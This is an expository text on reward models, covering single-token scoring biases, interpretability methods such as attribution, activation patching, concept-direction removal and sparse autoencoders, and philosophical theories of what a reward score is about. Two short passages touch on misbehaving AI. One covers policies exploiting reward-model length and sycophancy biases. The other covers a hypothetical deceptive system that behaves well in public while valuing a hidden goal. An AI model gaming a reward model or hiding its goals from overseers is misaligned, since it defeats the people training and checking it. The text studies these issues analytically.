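People train reward models on full responses, so a single token is an unusual input. The labels contain almost no information about whether "Freedom" on its own is better than "Love", so the network may score each word by its associations in the underlying language model. In a full answer, accuracy, clarity and relevance could outweigh those associations. On this view, the token studies found a real difference in how reward models score single tokens, but that difference does no harm.

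The researchers have a partial reply. Their prompts call for one-word answers, so such answers are at least appropriate, and the 2026 result held across 54 versions of the question. In the 2025 study, they also searched for longer answers with very high or very low scores by repeatedly swapping tokens. Several patterns persisted, such as low scores for code and high scores for answers that call the question subjective. But they ran this search on only one small Gemma-based model, and many of the answers they found were ungrammatical strings that no chatbot would write. They didn't test whether Llama and Gemma differ on longer text, and they say they didn't formally test the framing effects there either.

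The older study, by Eisenstein and colleagues, is a better reply to the objection because it used ordinary summaries and assistant replies, and its models still picked different responses more than half the time. The objection therefore fails against the general claim that equal accuracy and equal preference data don't determine a reward model's judgements. It is stronger against the specific claim that a Llama-based reward model would push a chatbot towards agency and a Gemma-based one towards communion. To test that claim, someone could train matched reward models on Llama and Gemma, have each choose among full answers to everyday questions about careers or families, and check whether those choices lean the same way as their choices of single words.

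## Reading a judgement from weights and activations

Preference data and test scores leave much about a reward model undetermined, but an engineer who has the model can also examine its internal computation. She can run it on any response, save every number it computes, change one and see how the score responds. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

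Researchers developed most of the field's tools for models that generate text, but reward models should in some ways be easier to study. Nadaf (2026) points out in *reward-lens* that a reward model has only one output to explain, while a chatbot has a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens. Preference data also already contain pairs of inputs to compare, and the scoring weights w determine in advance which direction in the activations affects the score.

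### How much each layer adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token. The list begins as the token's embedding, a learned set of numbers for that word or piece of a word. Each layer then adds to it twice. Its attention part adds information drawn from earlier tokens, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, another name for the feed-forward part) adds the result of processing that token's list. With L layers, the hidden state at the last token is therefore a sum:

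h = embedding + attn₁ + mlp₁ + … + attn_L + mlp_L

Substituting this sum into the scoring formula, r = w·h + b, gives:

r = w·embedding + w·attn₁ + w·mlp₁ + … + w·attn_L + w·mlp_L + b

A model with 32 layers has 64 such parts, so this method, called attribution along the scoring direction, splits its score into 65 amounts and the constant b. Subtracting one response's amounts from another's splits the margin in the same way.

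Real networks also normalise h before scoring it, commonly by dividing it by its root mean square, σ, and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. The constants can be folded into w, but σ depends on all the parts together. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) handled this in a language model by holding σ at its value from the original run. Each part's share is then its product with w, divided by that σ, and the shares add up exactly.

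Suppose two parts contribute 3 and 1 before normalisation and σ is 2. The score is 2, made up of 1.5 and 0.5. If the engineer deletes the larger part, σ changes too, perhaps to 1, and the score becomes 1 instead of 0.5. So the split is exact for the original run but doesn't predict the score in a different one.

### Reading the margin at each layer

An engineer can also multiply w by the running list after each layer, as though the network ended there. Nadaf calls this the reward lens, after the logit lens, which reads a language model's next-token predictions from its intermediate layers. For a pair of responses, the reward lens gives a margin after each layer. Suppose the toy model had four layers and the margins between A and B after them were 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. The margin first reaches half its final size at the third layer, three quarters of the way through the network. Nadaf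 calls this point the crystallisation depth.

The reward lens can miss a preference that is already present in an earlier layer. Training fits w to the output of the last layer, and an earlier layer may hold the same information along a different direction, which later layers then convert to the direction of w. A late crystallisation depth shows that the preference aligns with w late, but the network may have distinguished the two responses well before that.

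### Swapping activations between responses

Attribution and the reward lens only observe a run. Activation patching changes one by replacing a part's output with its output on another input. Nadaf's library does this in three ways:

- Noising runs the preferred response but gives one part its activations from the rejected response. If the score falls, the part was necessary for the preference.
- Denoising runs the rejected response and substitutes activations from the preferred one. If the score rises to match, the part is sufficient.
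- Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros. The network may never have seen such activations in training, so the result is harder to interpret.

According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a positive result identifies activations that handle the difference between the two inputs and applies only to the kind of prompt tested. If both responses are equally polite, for instance, patching won't find the parts of the network that respond to politeness.

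### Why the largest contributor may not matter

Attribution and patching can disagree completely, for example in a network with three parts. The first part outputs e = 1 along a direction orthogonal to w, so it adds nothing to the score directly. The second copies this number into the scoring direction, so m₁ = e. The third is a backup that adds whatever is missing, so m₂ = e − m₁. The score is m₁ + m₂ = 1 + 0 = 1.

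| Part | Amount it adds to the score | Fall in the score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| e | 0 | 1 |
| m₁ | 1 | 0 |
| m₂ | 0 | 0 |

Attribution assigns the whole score to m₁. But if the engineer sets m₁ to zero, the backup becomes 1 − 0 = 1 and the score stays the same, because r = m₁ + (e − m₁) = e for any value of m₁. Removing e sets both later parts, and therefore the score, to zero, even though e had an attribution of zero.

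Both measurements are correct. McGrath and colleagues distinguish a part's direct effect on the output from its total effect, which includes the changes it causes in later parts. Here m₁ has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, because the backup offsets it, while e has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 1. Removing parts one at a time would also make m₁ and m₂ each look dispensable, although removing both brings the score to zero.

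McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation in a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave it the beginnings of factual sentences and ablated one layer by replacing its output at the last token with its output on other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, and it appeared although the model was trained without randomly switching parts off. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than losing the layer's direct contribution alone would have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers, which have few layers after them to compensate.

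The compensation was only partial, whereas the toy backup made up the whole loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites a figure of about 0.7 for the share of the lost effect that was restored. At that rate, removing m₁ would still lower the score by about 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the repair by subtraction. If an attention head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, other parts have made up 0.3.

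m₂ follows the same formula whether or not m₁ is working, so it isn't a "backup" in the sense of a part that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that real networks work this way too. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the correct answer. They gradually varied the signal from these neurons, from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite answer, and measured how much 81 later directions contributed at each step. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal.

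Of those 68, 52 moved against the signal. Many of these were already pushing against the correct answer before the researchers changed anything, and they pushed less once the signal they opposed was removed. The toy network behaves the same way if m₁ overshoots to 1.5e. Then m₂ = −0.5, so attribution makes m₂ look like an obstacle, but m₂ supplies the entire score after m₁ is removed.

Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the strength of each response from the weights alone, by measuring how closely the key neurons' output direction matches a later part's input direction. The rank correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Examining the weights can therefore uncover some of the compensation that isn't visible in a single run's activations. But the researchers chose their 81 directions for their link to words for true and false, and they didn't test reward models.

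### The reward-lens study

Nadaf applied these methods to two reward models, each with eight billion parameters and 32 layers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ("Skywork") has a single scoring head. ArmoRM has 19 heads for different objectives and another network that weights their scores according to the prompt. Nadaf tested each model on about 695 pairs from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity.

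| Quality | Crystallisation depth, Skywork | Crystallisation depth, ArmoRM | Attribution–patching correlation, Skywork | Attribution–patching correlation, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 | not reported | not reported |
| Mean correlation | | | −0.256 | −0.027 |

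For all four qualities, Skywork's margin typically reached half its final size about nine tenths of the way through the network. ArmoRM's margin formed earlier and at more variable depths, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.34, compared with at most 0.13 for Skywork. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's several objectives.

Attribution traced most of the reward signal to the late MLP layers. The final MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs on helpfulness, safety and correctness in both models. In Skywork, the two or three MLPs before it appeared almost as often. Skywork's ten largest contributors were also nearly the same across qualities, with an average overlap of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ArmoRM's overlaps averaged between 0.50 and 0.58.

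To compare attribution with patching, Nadaf took the first pair for each quality, patched all 64 parts one at a time by noising, and ranked the parts by each measure. The rank correlations averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, whereas close agreement would give values near 1. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs scored highest by attribution, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The first two MLPs and the first attention layer scored highest by patching, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09, and patching the late MLPs had almost no effect.

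This headline result rests on little evidence. The correlations come from only three pairs per model, because patching every part took about 30 minutes a pair, compared with ten seconds for attribution. Nadaf, the paper's only author, recommends treating the individual figures as point estimates. For ArmoRM, attribution used the plain average of the 19 scoring directions, but the real model weights them differently for each prompt. The library's layer-by-layer projections also leave out the final normalisation, so they only approximate the exact split.

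Nadaf's explanation that the network can do without a late MLP because parallel paths compensate is also open to question. No layer comes after the last MLP, so only the final normalisation could compensate for it. The patching procedure suggests a different explanation. The library copies activations from one response into the other position by position, up to the end of the shorter one. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original activations. The head scores only that token, so patching the last MLP can't change the score in that case, however much the layer contributes.

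For early layers, the procedure has the opposite bias. It replaces an early layer's output at every token position that both responses have, and later attention layers carry the change to the last token, whereas attribution counts only what the layer adds at the last token itself. The effect of 30.31 also looks too large to be a transferred preference. If a patch made the preferred response score the same as the rejected one, its score would fall by the margin between them, which averaged 6.4 for helpfulness. A fall of 30 probably means that mixing activations from two unrelated sentences disrupted the calculation.

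The study shows that the two methods, as the library implements them, give very different rankings. It provides much less evidence about how often reward models have backups. The algebra and the work on language models are better evidence for that, because McGrath and colleagues measured both effects at the same token and over many prompts. Someone could repeat the reward-model test fairly by patching only the last token in a few hundred pairs.

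### Finding and removing a concept direction

Attribution by layer shows which layer a contribution comes from but doesn't connect it to a quality of the response, such as hedging. To make that connection, researchers can collect two groups of responses that differ mainly in that quality, average the hidden states of each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a concept direction, and the angle between it and w shows whether moving the hidden state in that direction would raise the score.

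Nadaf extracted six such directions. In Skywork, their cosines with w ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. Adding a multiple of each direction to the activations changed the score linearly. This may not be separate causal evidence, because each slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's cosine. Adding the direction just before a linear scoring head would produce the same pattern, since the change in score there is linear by definition. Oddly, confidence and hedging, which are near opposites, both raised the score by similar amounts. In ArmoRM, no cosine exceeded 0.08.

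Finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the score depends on it. Naseem (2026) makes this point about probes in general in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*. If the toy model's head had weights (2, 0), a probe could still read politeness from the hidden state, but politeness wouldn't affect the score.

Removing the direction is a better test. If v is a concept direction of length 1, subtracting its component from h changes the score to

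r = w·h − (w·v)(v·h) + b

With a linear head, this is the same as leaving h alone and replacing the scoring weights w with w − (w·v)v. In the toy model, with w = (2, 1) and a politeness direction of (0, 1), the new weights are (2, 0) and politeness no longer affects the score. If the polite examples were also more accurate, the direction might instead come out as (0.6, 0.8). Then w·v = 2 and the new weights are (0.8, −0.6), so the model penalises politeness and the weight on accuracy falls from 2 to 0.8.

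Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models. The unmodified models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Removing the hedging direction reduced this drop in all five. Removing a length direction from an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, cut the rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. The researchers had found that direction using school mathematics problems, but removing it also worked on a general benchmark. None of the changes lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by more than about one percentage point.

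The method failed for sycophancy, which here means preferring an answer because the user suggested it. Fein and colleagues used only questions that each model had answered correctly without a suggestion. When the user then proposed a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The researchers conclude that the direction overlaps with signals the model needs, as the tilted direction did in the toy example.

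Separately named faults do not always have separate directions, either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that responses exploiting a reward model's bias toward length and those exploiting its bias toward sycophancy produced activations in nearly the same region. A detector trained on one kind of exploit worked on the other, and a policy trained to use only one also used the other more.

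A removable direction can carry useful information in one model and not in another. Fein and colleagues appended statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the statement each model preferred and whether the model had ranked the answer correctly. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in a Skywork model built on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in one built on Llama.

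### Sparse autoencoder features

Concept directions can reveal only qualities that somebody thought to test. Sparse autoencoders search for directions without a list. Networks appear to represent more features than a hidden state has entries, using overlapping directions, so a single entry often mixes several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

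h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Here dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary and fᵢ is how strongly that direction is active on this input. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum reconstructs h as closely as possible while most of the fᵢ are zero. Multiplying the sum by w splits the score again, now by feature, and feature i contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ). The part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct also contributes to the score, so the split is approximate unless the engineer adds that part's contribution as a separate term.

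*IR³* (2026) uses this sum as a scorecard for auditing reward functions, with positive and negative entries for each feature. Nadaf's library also includes the method, but the paper reports no experiment with it.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for features related to safety. They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, then fitted a dictionary of 16,384 features to activations three quarters of the way through the network, with 64 features active at a time. They ranked the features by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers, and had GPT-4o rate the top ones for relevance to safety, which left 32. Human raters checked 500 random features and gave the same rating as GPT-4o for over 80% of them, and no pair of ratings differed by more than two points out of five.

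The top-ranked feature, number 1472, was more active on chosen answers, although GPT-4o described it as capturing content that takes part in or promotes harm. This may be because good refusals often name the harm they refuse to assist with. A feature's label can therefore mislead readers about whether the feature is associated with chosen or rejected answers.

Shi and colleagues then used the 32 features to select training data. They flipped the labels of the 5% of pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers and trained new reward models. The smaller model's score on the safety part of RewardBench fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score for ordinary chat rose slightly, from 89.4 to 91.3. Flipping a random 5% left safety at 92.8. Flipping pairs chosen by reward margin reduced safety to 77.7 but also reduced chat to 57.5. Discarding the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised the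 smaller model's safety score to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5.

The features are good at identifying which training pairs teach safety. But the researchers changed the training data and not the features, so this isn't quite evidence that the original reward model's scores depend on those features.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, ensured that the score depends on the autoencoder's features by building the autoencoder into the reward model. They kept the lower half of a Llama network, passed the last token's activations through the autoencoder's encoder and put the scoring head directly on the features. The score is exactly the sum of each active feature times its weight. Their best model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a Skywork model nearly twice its size. It scored 68.4 with a randomly initialised encoder,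 so the pretrained features helped.

GPT-4o labelled these features too. A feature it labelled as calculations and programming had a positive weight, and one it labelled as harmful actions and advice had a negative weight. The labels fit loosely. The examples for "ethical considerations" include a stock offer to answer further questions, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and change address often.

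Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, and the distribution of all other scores barely changed. The stability of the other scores is partly a result of the design, since a feature that is inactive on a response can't affect its score. A comparison with the rejected answers to the same safety prompts would be more informative, but the researchers pooled those answers with all the other responses, where a shift could easily go unnoticed.

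### Why an exact sum may not be an explanation

Zhang and colleagues' reward model shows the difference between determining a score and making it understandable. Anyone can check the addition that produces the score, but it explains the score only if the features correspond to something a person can recognise in the response.

The arithmetic also doesn't single out one set of features. In the toy model, response A's score of 2.0 is 1.8 for accuracy plus 0.2 for politeness. But its hidden state, (0.9, 0.2), can also be written as 0.7 × (1, 0) plus 0.2 × (1, 1), and those two directions have weights of 2 and 3. If we call them plain accuracy and courteous accuracy, they contribute 1.4 and 0.6 to the score. Both accounts are complete and add up to 2.0. Barez and colleagues list this problem among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, which can produce different features when trained with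 a different random seed, or split one feature into several.

A layer-by-layer account is even further from giving a reason. A writer who knew that the last MLP added 5.6 to a margin still couldn't tell what to change to improve the rejected response. The formula r = 2a + p is more useful, provided that a and p really measure accuracy and politeness, because it predicts the scores of responses that nobody has run through the model. Fein and colleagues' length direction is predictive in a more modest way, since removing it had the expected effect on new prompts. The 65 amounts that make up one response's score can't be used to predict the 65 that the network computes for the next response.

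## Whether internal states fix what the score is about

An engineer can calculate the toy model's score from a and p without knowing that a stands for accuracy. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state stands for, or is about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the content of the thought that blossoms are forming is that blossoms are forming, not that the sun is shining. A reward model's weights and input fix the number it gives, but they may not be enough to make that number a judgement of helpfulness rather than of length or whatever pleases raters. Theories of content differ on what else would be needed.

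### Two reward models with identical weights

Suppose two companies build reward models from the same open language model. They train on the same pairs of responses, in the same order, with the same program. One company asks its raters which response in each pair is more honest, and the other asks which is more polite. In every pair the more honest response is also the more polite one, so both companies collect the same labels. Their training runs then perform the same calculations and end with the same weights.

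After training, both models score a pair unlike any in the data, a blunt truth and a courteous lie. Each gives the truth 1.4 and the lie 1.8. If the honesty company's model is judging honesty and the politeness company's model is judging politeness, the first is wrong and the second is right. But if the weights fix what the score is about, the two models must be judging the same thing, so either both are wrong or neither is.

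Labels rarely coincide this perfectly, but raters who pick the more helpful of two answers may well pick the longer or more confident one most of the time. *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975) gives a parallel from language. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, then the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to exactly the same animals but differ in meaning.

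### Content from the surroundings

According to Dierig's *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, externalists deny that mental states supervene on internal states. They think two people could have identical internal states but different mental states. Putnam (1973) argued that nothing could satisfy two assumptions about meaning at once. One is that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a term's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it is true of.

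His best-known argument imagines Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition:

1. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts, feelings and inner speech.
2. The word "water" applied to H₂O when the man on Earth used it, and to XYZ when his double did.
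3. So a speaker's psychological state does not by itself determine what his words apply to.

A critic could reject premise 2 by saying that "water" covered both liquids in 1750. Putnam replies that someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, even if nobody yet knows what makes two samples the same. An Earth speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have made a mistake that chemists could later discover.

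This argument fits the reward models imperfectly, because the two planets contain different liquids, whereas the two companies used the same texts and differed only in the question they asked their raters. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, offers a closer match. A patient who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh, and the doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines that the patient's life had been physically identical, down to the words he heard and spoke, but that the doctors and dictionaries around him used "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge says the patient would then never have believed that he had arthritis in his thigh, because the word he had learned would not have meant arthritis. His beliefs would differ although everything inside him was the same. The Internet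 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this view social externalism.

Applied to the two companies, the argument would run as follows:

1. What a state is about depends partly on the standards of the practice it belongs to.
2. The honesty company's ratings, training and use of the scores all belong to a practice whose standard is honesty.
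3. The politeness company's practice has a different standard.
4. So the two scores are about different things, although the weights are identical.

Premise 1 is harder to accept for a reward model than for Burge's patient, who shares a word with his doctor and gives up his claim when the doctor corrects him. A scalar reward model has no tendency to defer, and will keep scoring the courteous lie higher until somebody changes its weights. A generative judge that writes "this response is more honest" is closer to the patient, since it uses a public word learned from human text. The argument is controversial even for people. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that Burge's examples don't show that every ascription of belief depends on the believer's social surroundings.

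### Content from function

Teleological theories make content depend at least partly on function. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and monkeys that hear them run into trees, look up or look down, respectively. According to David Papineau's *Teleosemantics*, one of these calls is about leopards because a leopard's presence makes running into a tree the right response for survival. On this view, the listener's behaviour fixes the content, regardless of what the caller saw or heard.

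A reward model resembles the caller, and the training algorithm that uses its scores resembles the listener. The monkeys' calls owe their function to evolution, but a tool can get one from its user. In an example from *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a screwdriver inherits the function of driving a particular screw into a particular piece of wood from the intention of the person holding it. This suggests the following argument:

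1. A signal represents the condition under which the response to it does what it is supposed to do.
2. The training algorithm responds to a high score by making the policy write more text like the text that earned it.
3. The honesty company built the system to make a chatbot honest, so that response does what it is supposed to do only if the high-scoring text is honest.
4. So the honesty company's score represents honesty and, by the same reasoning, the politeness company's represents politeness.

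This account allows for error. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* argues that a device's function depends on its history, not its present abilities, so a device can have a function it fails to perform. The honesty company's model can therefore misrepresent the courteous lie.

But the conclusion follows only if the companies' intentions count as part of the relevant history. If only the training run counts, the histories are the same, because both runs adjusted the weights to fit the same labels. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* discuss a natural case of two properties that coincide. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat is also the way to oxygen-free water. Millikan takes the magnets to represent oxygen-free water, because that is what the bacteria need. Nothing in a training run has a greater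 need for honesty than for politeness, so needs can't settle which of the two the score is about.

Theories that rely on history also face an objection that *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* examines. Suppose lightning struck a swamp and assembled a physical duplicate of a human being. The duplicate would have no history, so on these theories its states would be about nothing, but critics find it obvious that it would have thoughts. The equivalent for a reward model is a random number generator that happens to write out the companies' weights. A model with those weights would give the same scores as theirs, but it is much less obvious that its scores would be about anything.

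The score may be both a description and a directive. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, proposes that some representations are both at once. She illustrates the difference with a grocery list, which is directive when the shopper has to make the bag match the list and descriptive when the list has to match what is already in the bag. The score of 1.8 would differ between the companies as a description, since one treats it as a measure of honesty and the other as a measure of politeness, but for both it would be the same directive to make this response more likely.

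### Content from internal role

An internalist can argue that a state's content depends on its role inside the system, meaning its causes and effects. Because the two models have identical weights, the same inputs produce each activation in both, and it changes the score by the same amount. Each activation therefore has the same role in both models, so on this view they judge the same thing.

Putnam calls the states this argument relies on narrow, because they presuppose nothing outside the individual. Jealousy in the ordinary sense is not narrow, since nobody can be jealous of a person who doesn't exist. Putnam thought that restricting psychology to narrow states was worthwhile only if those states formed a causally closed system to a significant degree. He took three centuries of failure in psychology as strong evidence against the restriction. But a reward model easily meets his condition,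 because its weights, input and arithmetic produce every activation and score. His objection is therefore no reason to reject a narrow account of how the scores come about.

The shared content is harder to identify. Suppose further tests show that both models compute h + 2q, where h is honesty and q is politeness. The blunt truth, with h = 1 and q = 0.2, gets 1.4, and the courteous lie, with h = 0 and q = 0.9, gets 1.8. If an internalist says that both models judge this mixture, then the lie's higher score is correct, and so is every other score the models give, because the content is whatever the score follows. A score that could never be wrong would hardly count as a judgement. The internalist could say that only the models' responses under normal conditions fix the content, but *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* warns that what is statistically normal varies too much to settle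 this. A red face, for example, may be a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment.

### Only a number

On the deflationary view, the score is only a number that people describe in different ways. The weights, input and arithmetic already explain every score and its effects on a policy. Saying that the score is about honesty adds no predictions, and no theory reliably singles out one content for it. Frances Egan, a philosopher commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that no current naturalistic theory gives mental representations content as fine-grained and determinate as people assume they have. The deflationist concludes that "honesty score" and "politeness score" are labels that suit different users.

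Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (2014) gives this view some unintended support through its discussion of a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that it always faces him. He passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never gets behind it, and the puzzle is whether he has gone round it. Usually someone who does the first also does the second, and past usage doesn't determine what to say when only one happens. The phrase "judges honesty" may work the same way. The raters' question, the developers' purpose and the qualities that raise the score usually roughly agree, but in the story of the two companies they don't.

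An engineer who knew the weights, the training records and the purposes of both companies would probably have no further fact to learn about what the scores are about. Some labels would still be wrong. Saying that the score measures honesty implies that it will follow honesty when honesty and politeness conflict, but the score given to the courteous lie shows that it doesn't.

### Values in how possibilities are divided

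According to another argument, part of what an agent values lies in how it groups possibilities before any reward is attached to them. No agent can consider every detail of its situation, so it has to group situations and actions into kinds. In people, this grouping contains information about values that their current rewards don't. For example, someone who has given up a religion with dietary laws may still plan dinner by asking "meat or dairy?" The grouping comes from identifiable sources, including past values and language. French speakers watching a video are more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changes direction, a change that French verbs for motion also mark.

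The grouping affects choices too. A buyer who cares about birds, but sorts windows by single or double glazing rather than by whether birds can see the coating, may choose windows that kill more birds. On this argument, such groupings are part of what people value. One could object that they merely reflect values. This is plausible for a robot whose designer chose its categories to suit a fixed reward, but less so for people, whose categories come partly from other sources and don't always change when their rewards do.

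A reward model resembles people in this respect, because most of its features come from the underlying language model. If the layers beneath the scoring head gave an honest answer and a dishonest one the same hidden state, no choice of scoring weights could separate them. An engineer who looked for the model's values only in the scoring weights would miss part of them. But the argument is about agents that plan, and a reward model doesn't plan. We also can't use the argument to distinguish the two companies' models, which sort responses identically.

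### Judging values by behaviour alone

A 2025 argument for behaviourism about AI values starts from the observation that nobody has a test for whether an AI system "truly cares" about people or only imitates caring. Researchers could drop the question, discuss reward functions, estimates of future reward and the resulting behaviour instead, and still predict how a system that cared would act differently from an imitator. On this approach, a reward model more or less defines the values of a system trained against it.

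The same argument includes an exception for deception. A system might behave well in public while some part of it assigns value according to a hidden goal, and researchers would then have to test its parts separately or look inside it. Behaviourists also have to decide which behaviour counts. The toy model and its 2090 rival have the same values if only tested behaviour counts, but different values if behaviour on every possible text counts.

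The two companies' models behave identically on every text, so a behaviourist agrees with the internalist that they judge the same thing. If two networks reach the same scores by different calculations, however, an internalist can say they judge different things, while a behaviourist must say they judge the same thing.

### Separating kinds of value in language models

Two experiments from 2026 tested what a model's evaluations respond to by separating qualities that usually occur together. Both studied language models, not reward models.

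Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models confuse moral, grammatical and economic value. They took 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral and wrote four versions of each, with grammatical errors increasing from one version to the next. In another set of 68 sentences, they varied the price of an irrelevant object, such as a nurse's watch, which was either a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

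Many models did not keep their ratings of morality and grammar separate, though large closed models did. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B, and morality mostly influenced the grammar ratings, rather than the reverse. Gemma's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with people's and hardly varied with grammar. Its grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with people's grammar ratings but also 0.40 with their moral ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave −3.77 for grammar to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. Qwen's ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with morality but at most 0.30 with actual prices.

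The researchers then computed a concept direction for morality from 48 virtuous and 48 harmful sentences, and reversed the activations along it while the model gave its ratings. At the best layer, the correlation between Qwen's economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, and its grammar ratings also improved. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently. Reversal is a stronger intervention than removal, which the researchers had found unreliable.

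This is causal evidence that a rating labelled "grammar" depends on something besides grammar. That something may not be morality as such. Virtuous acts are also more pleasant to read about than harmful ones, so a general direction for pleasantness could have similar effects. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute about content either. An externalist can call −3.77 a mistaken rating of grammar, since the prompt was about grammar, while an internalist can call it an accurate rating of a mixture. Cho and colleagues didn't test any reward models, but they found the same overlap in the activations of models without instruction tuning, and reward models built on such models may inherit it.

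In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked what the seemingly moral parts of a model respond to. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgement by some norm, and contains the word "morally". A part that affects the answer might respond to any of these. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, which left 80 moral pairs, 107 about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, and 40 descriptive pairs about things such as harvests. They ran all 227 pairs through 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, with and without "morally" at the end.

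They had already used activation patching on other moral pairs to select ten attention heads in each model. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the effect for moral judgements as for judgements by other norms, such as those of a rude guest or a badly trimmed hedge. The ratio was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). "Moral" therefore seems too narrow a name for these heads, and even "normative" may be. Without "morally", their share was just as large for phrases about winning or losing a raffle, which involve good or bad luck but no judgement of conduct.

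The models did rely on these heads. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark by other researchers, removing them reduced the score gap between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for removing ten random heads.

The sparse autoencoder features that had separated moral from neutral prompts mostly responded to the word "morally". They were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive phrases ending in that word as on moral ones, and nearly inactive when the word was absent. The models still carried information about which norm applied. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", they favoured the annotators' choice among five standards 81% to 92% of the time. But this information had little effect on their verdicts. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing or swapping a direction for moral words weakened the moral preference by only 2% to 11%.

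Liga and colleagues measured most verdicts by the probabilities of words such as "good" and "wrong". When the models chose between two labelled options instead, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than any of the random removals in only about half of the models. The researchers also say patching shows that a head can change a verdict, but not exactly what the head computes. Shared heads might help explain why moral value affects ratings of grammar, but if sharing were the only cause, we would expect grammar to affect moral ratings too, and Cho and colleagues found hardly any such effect.

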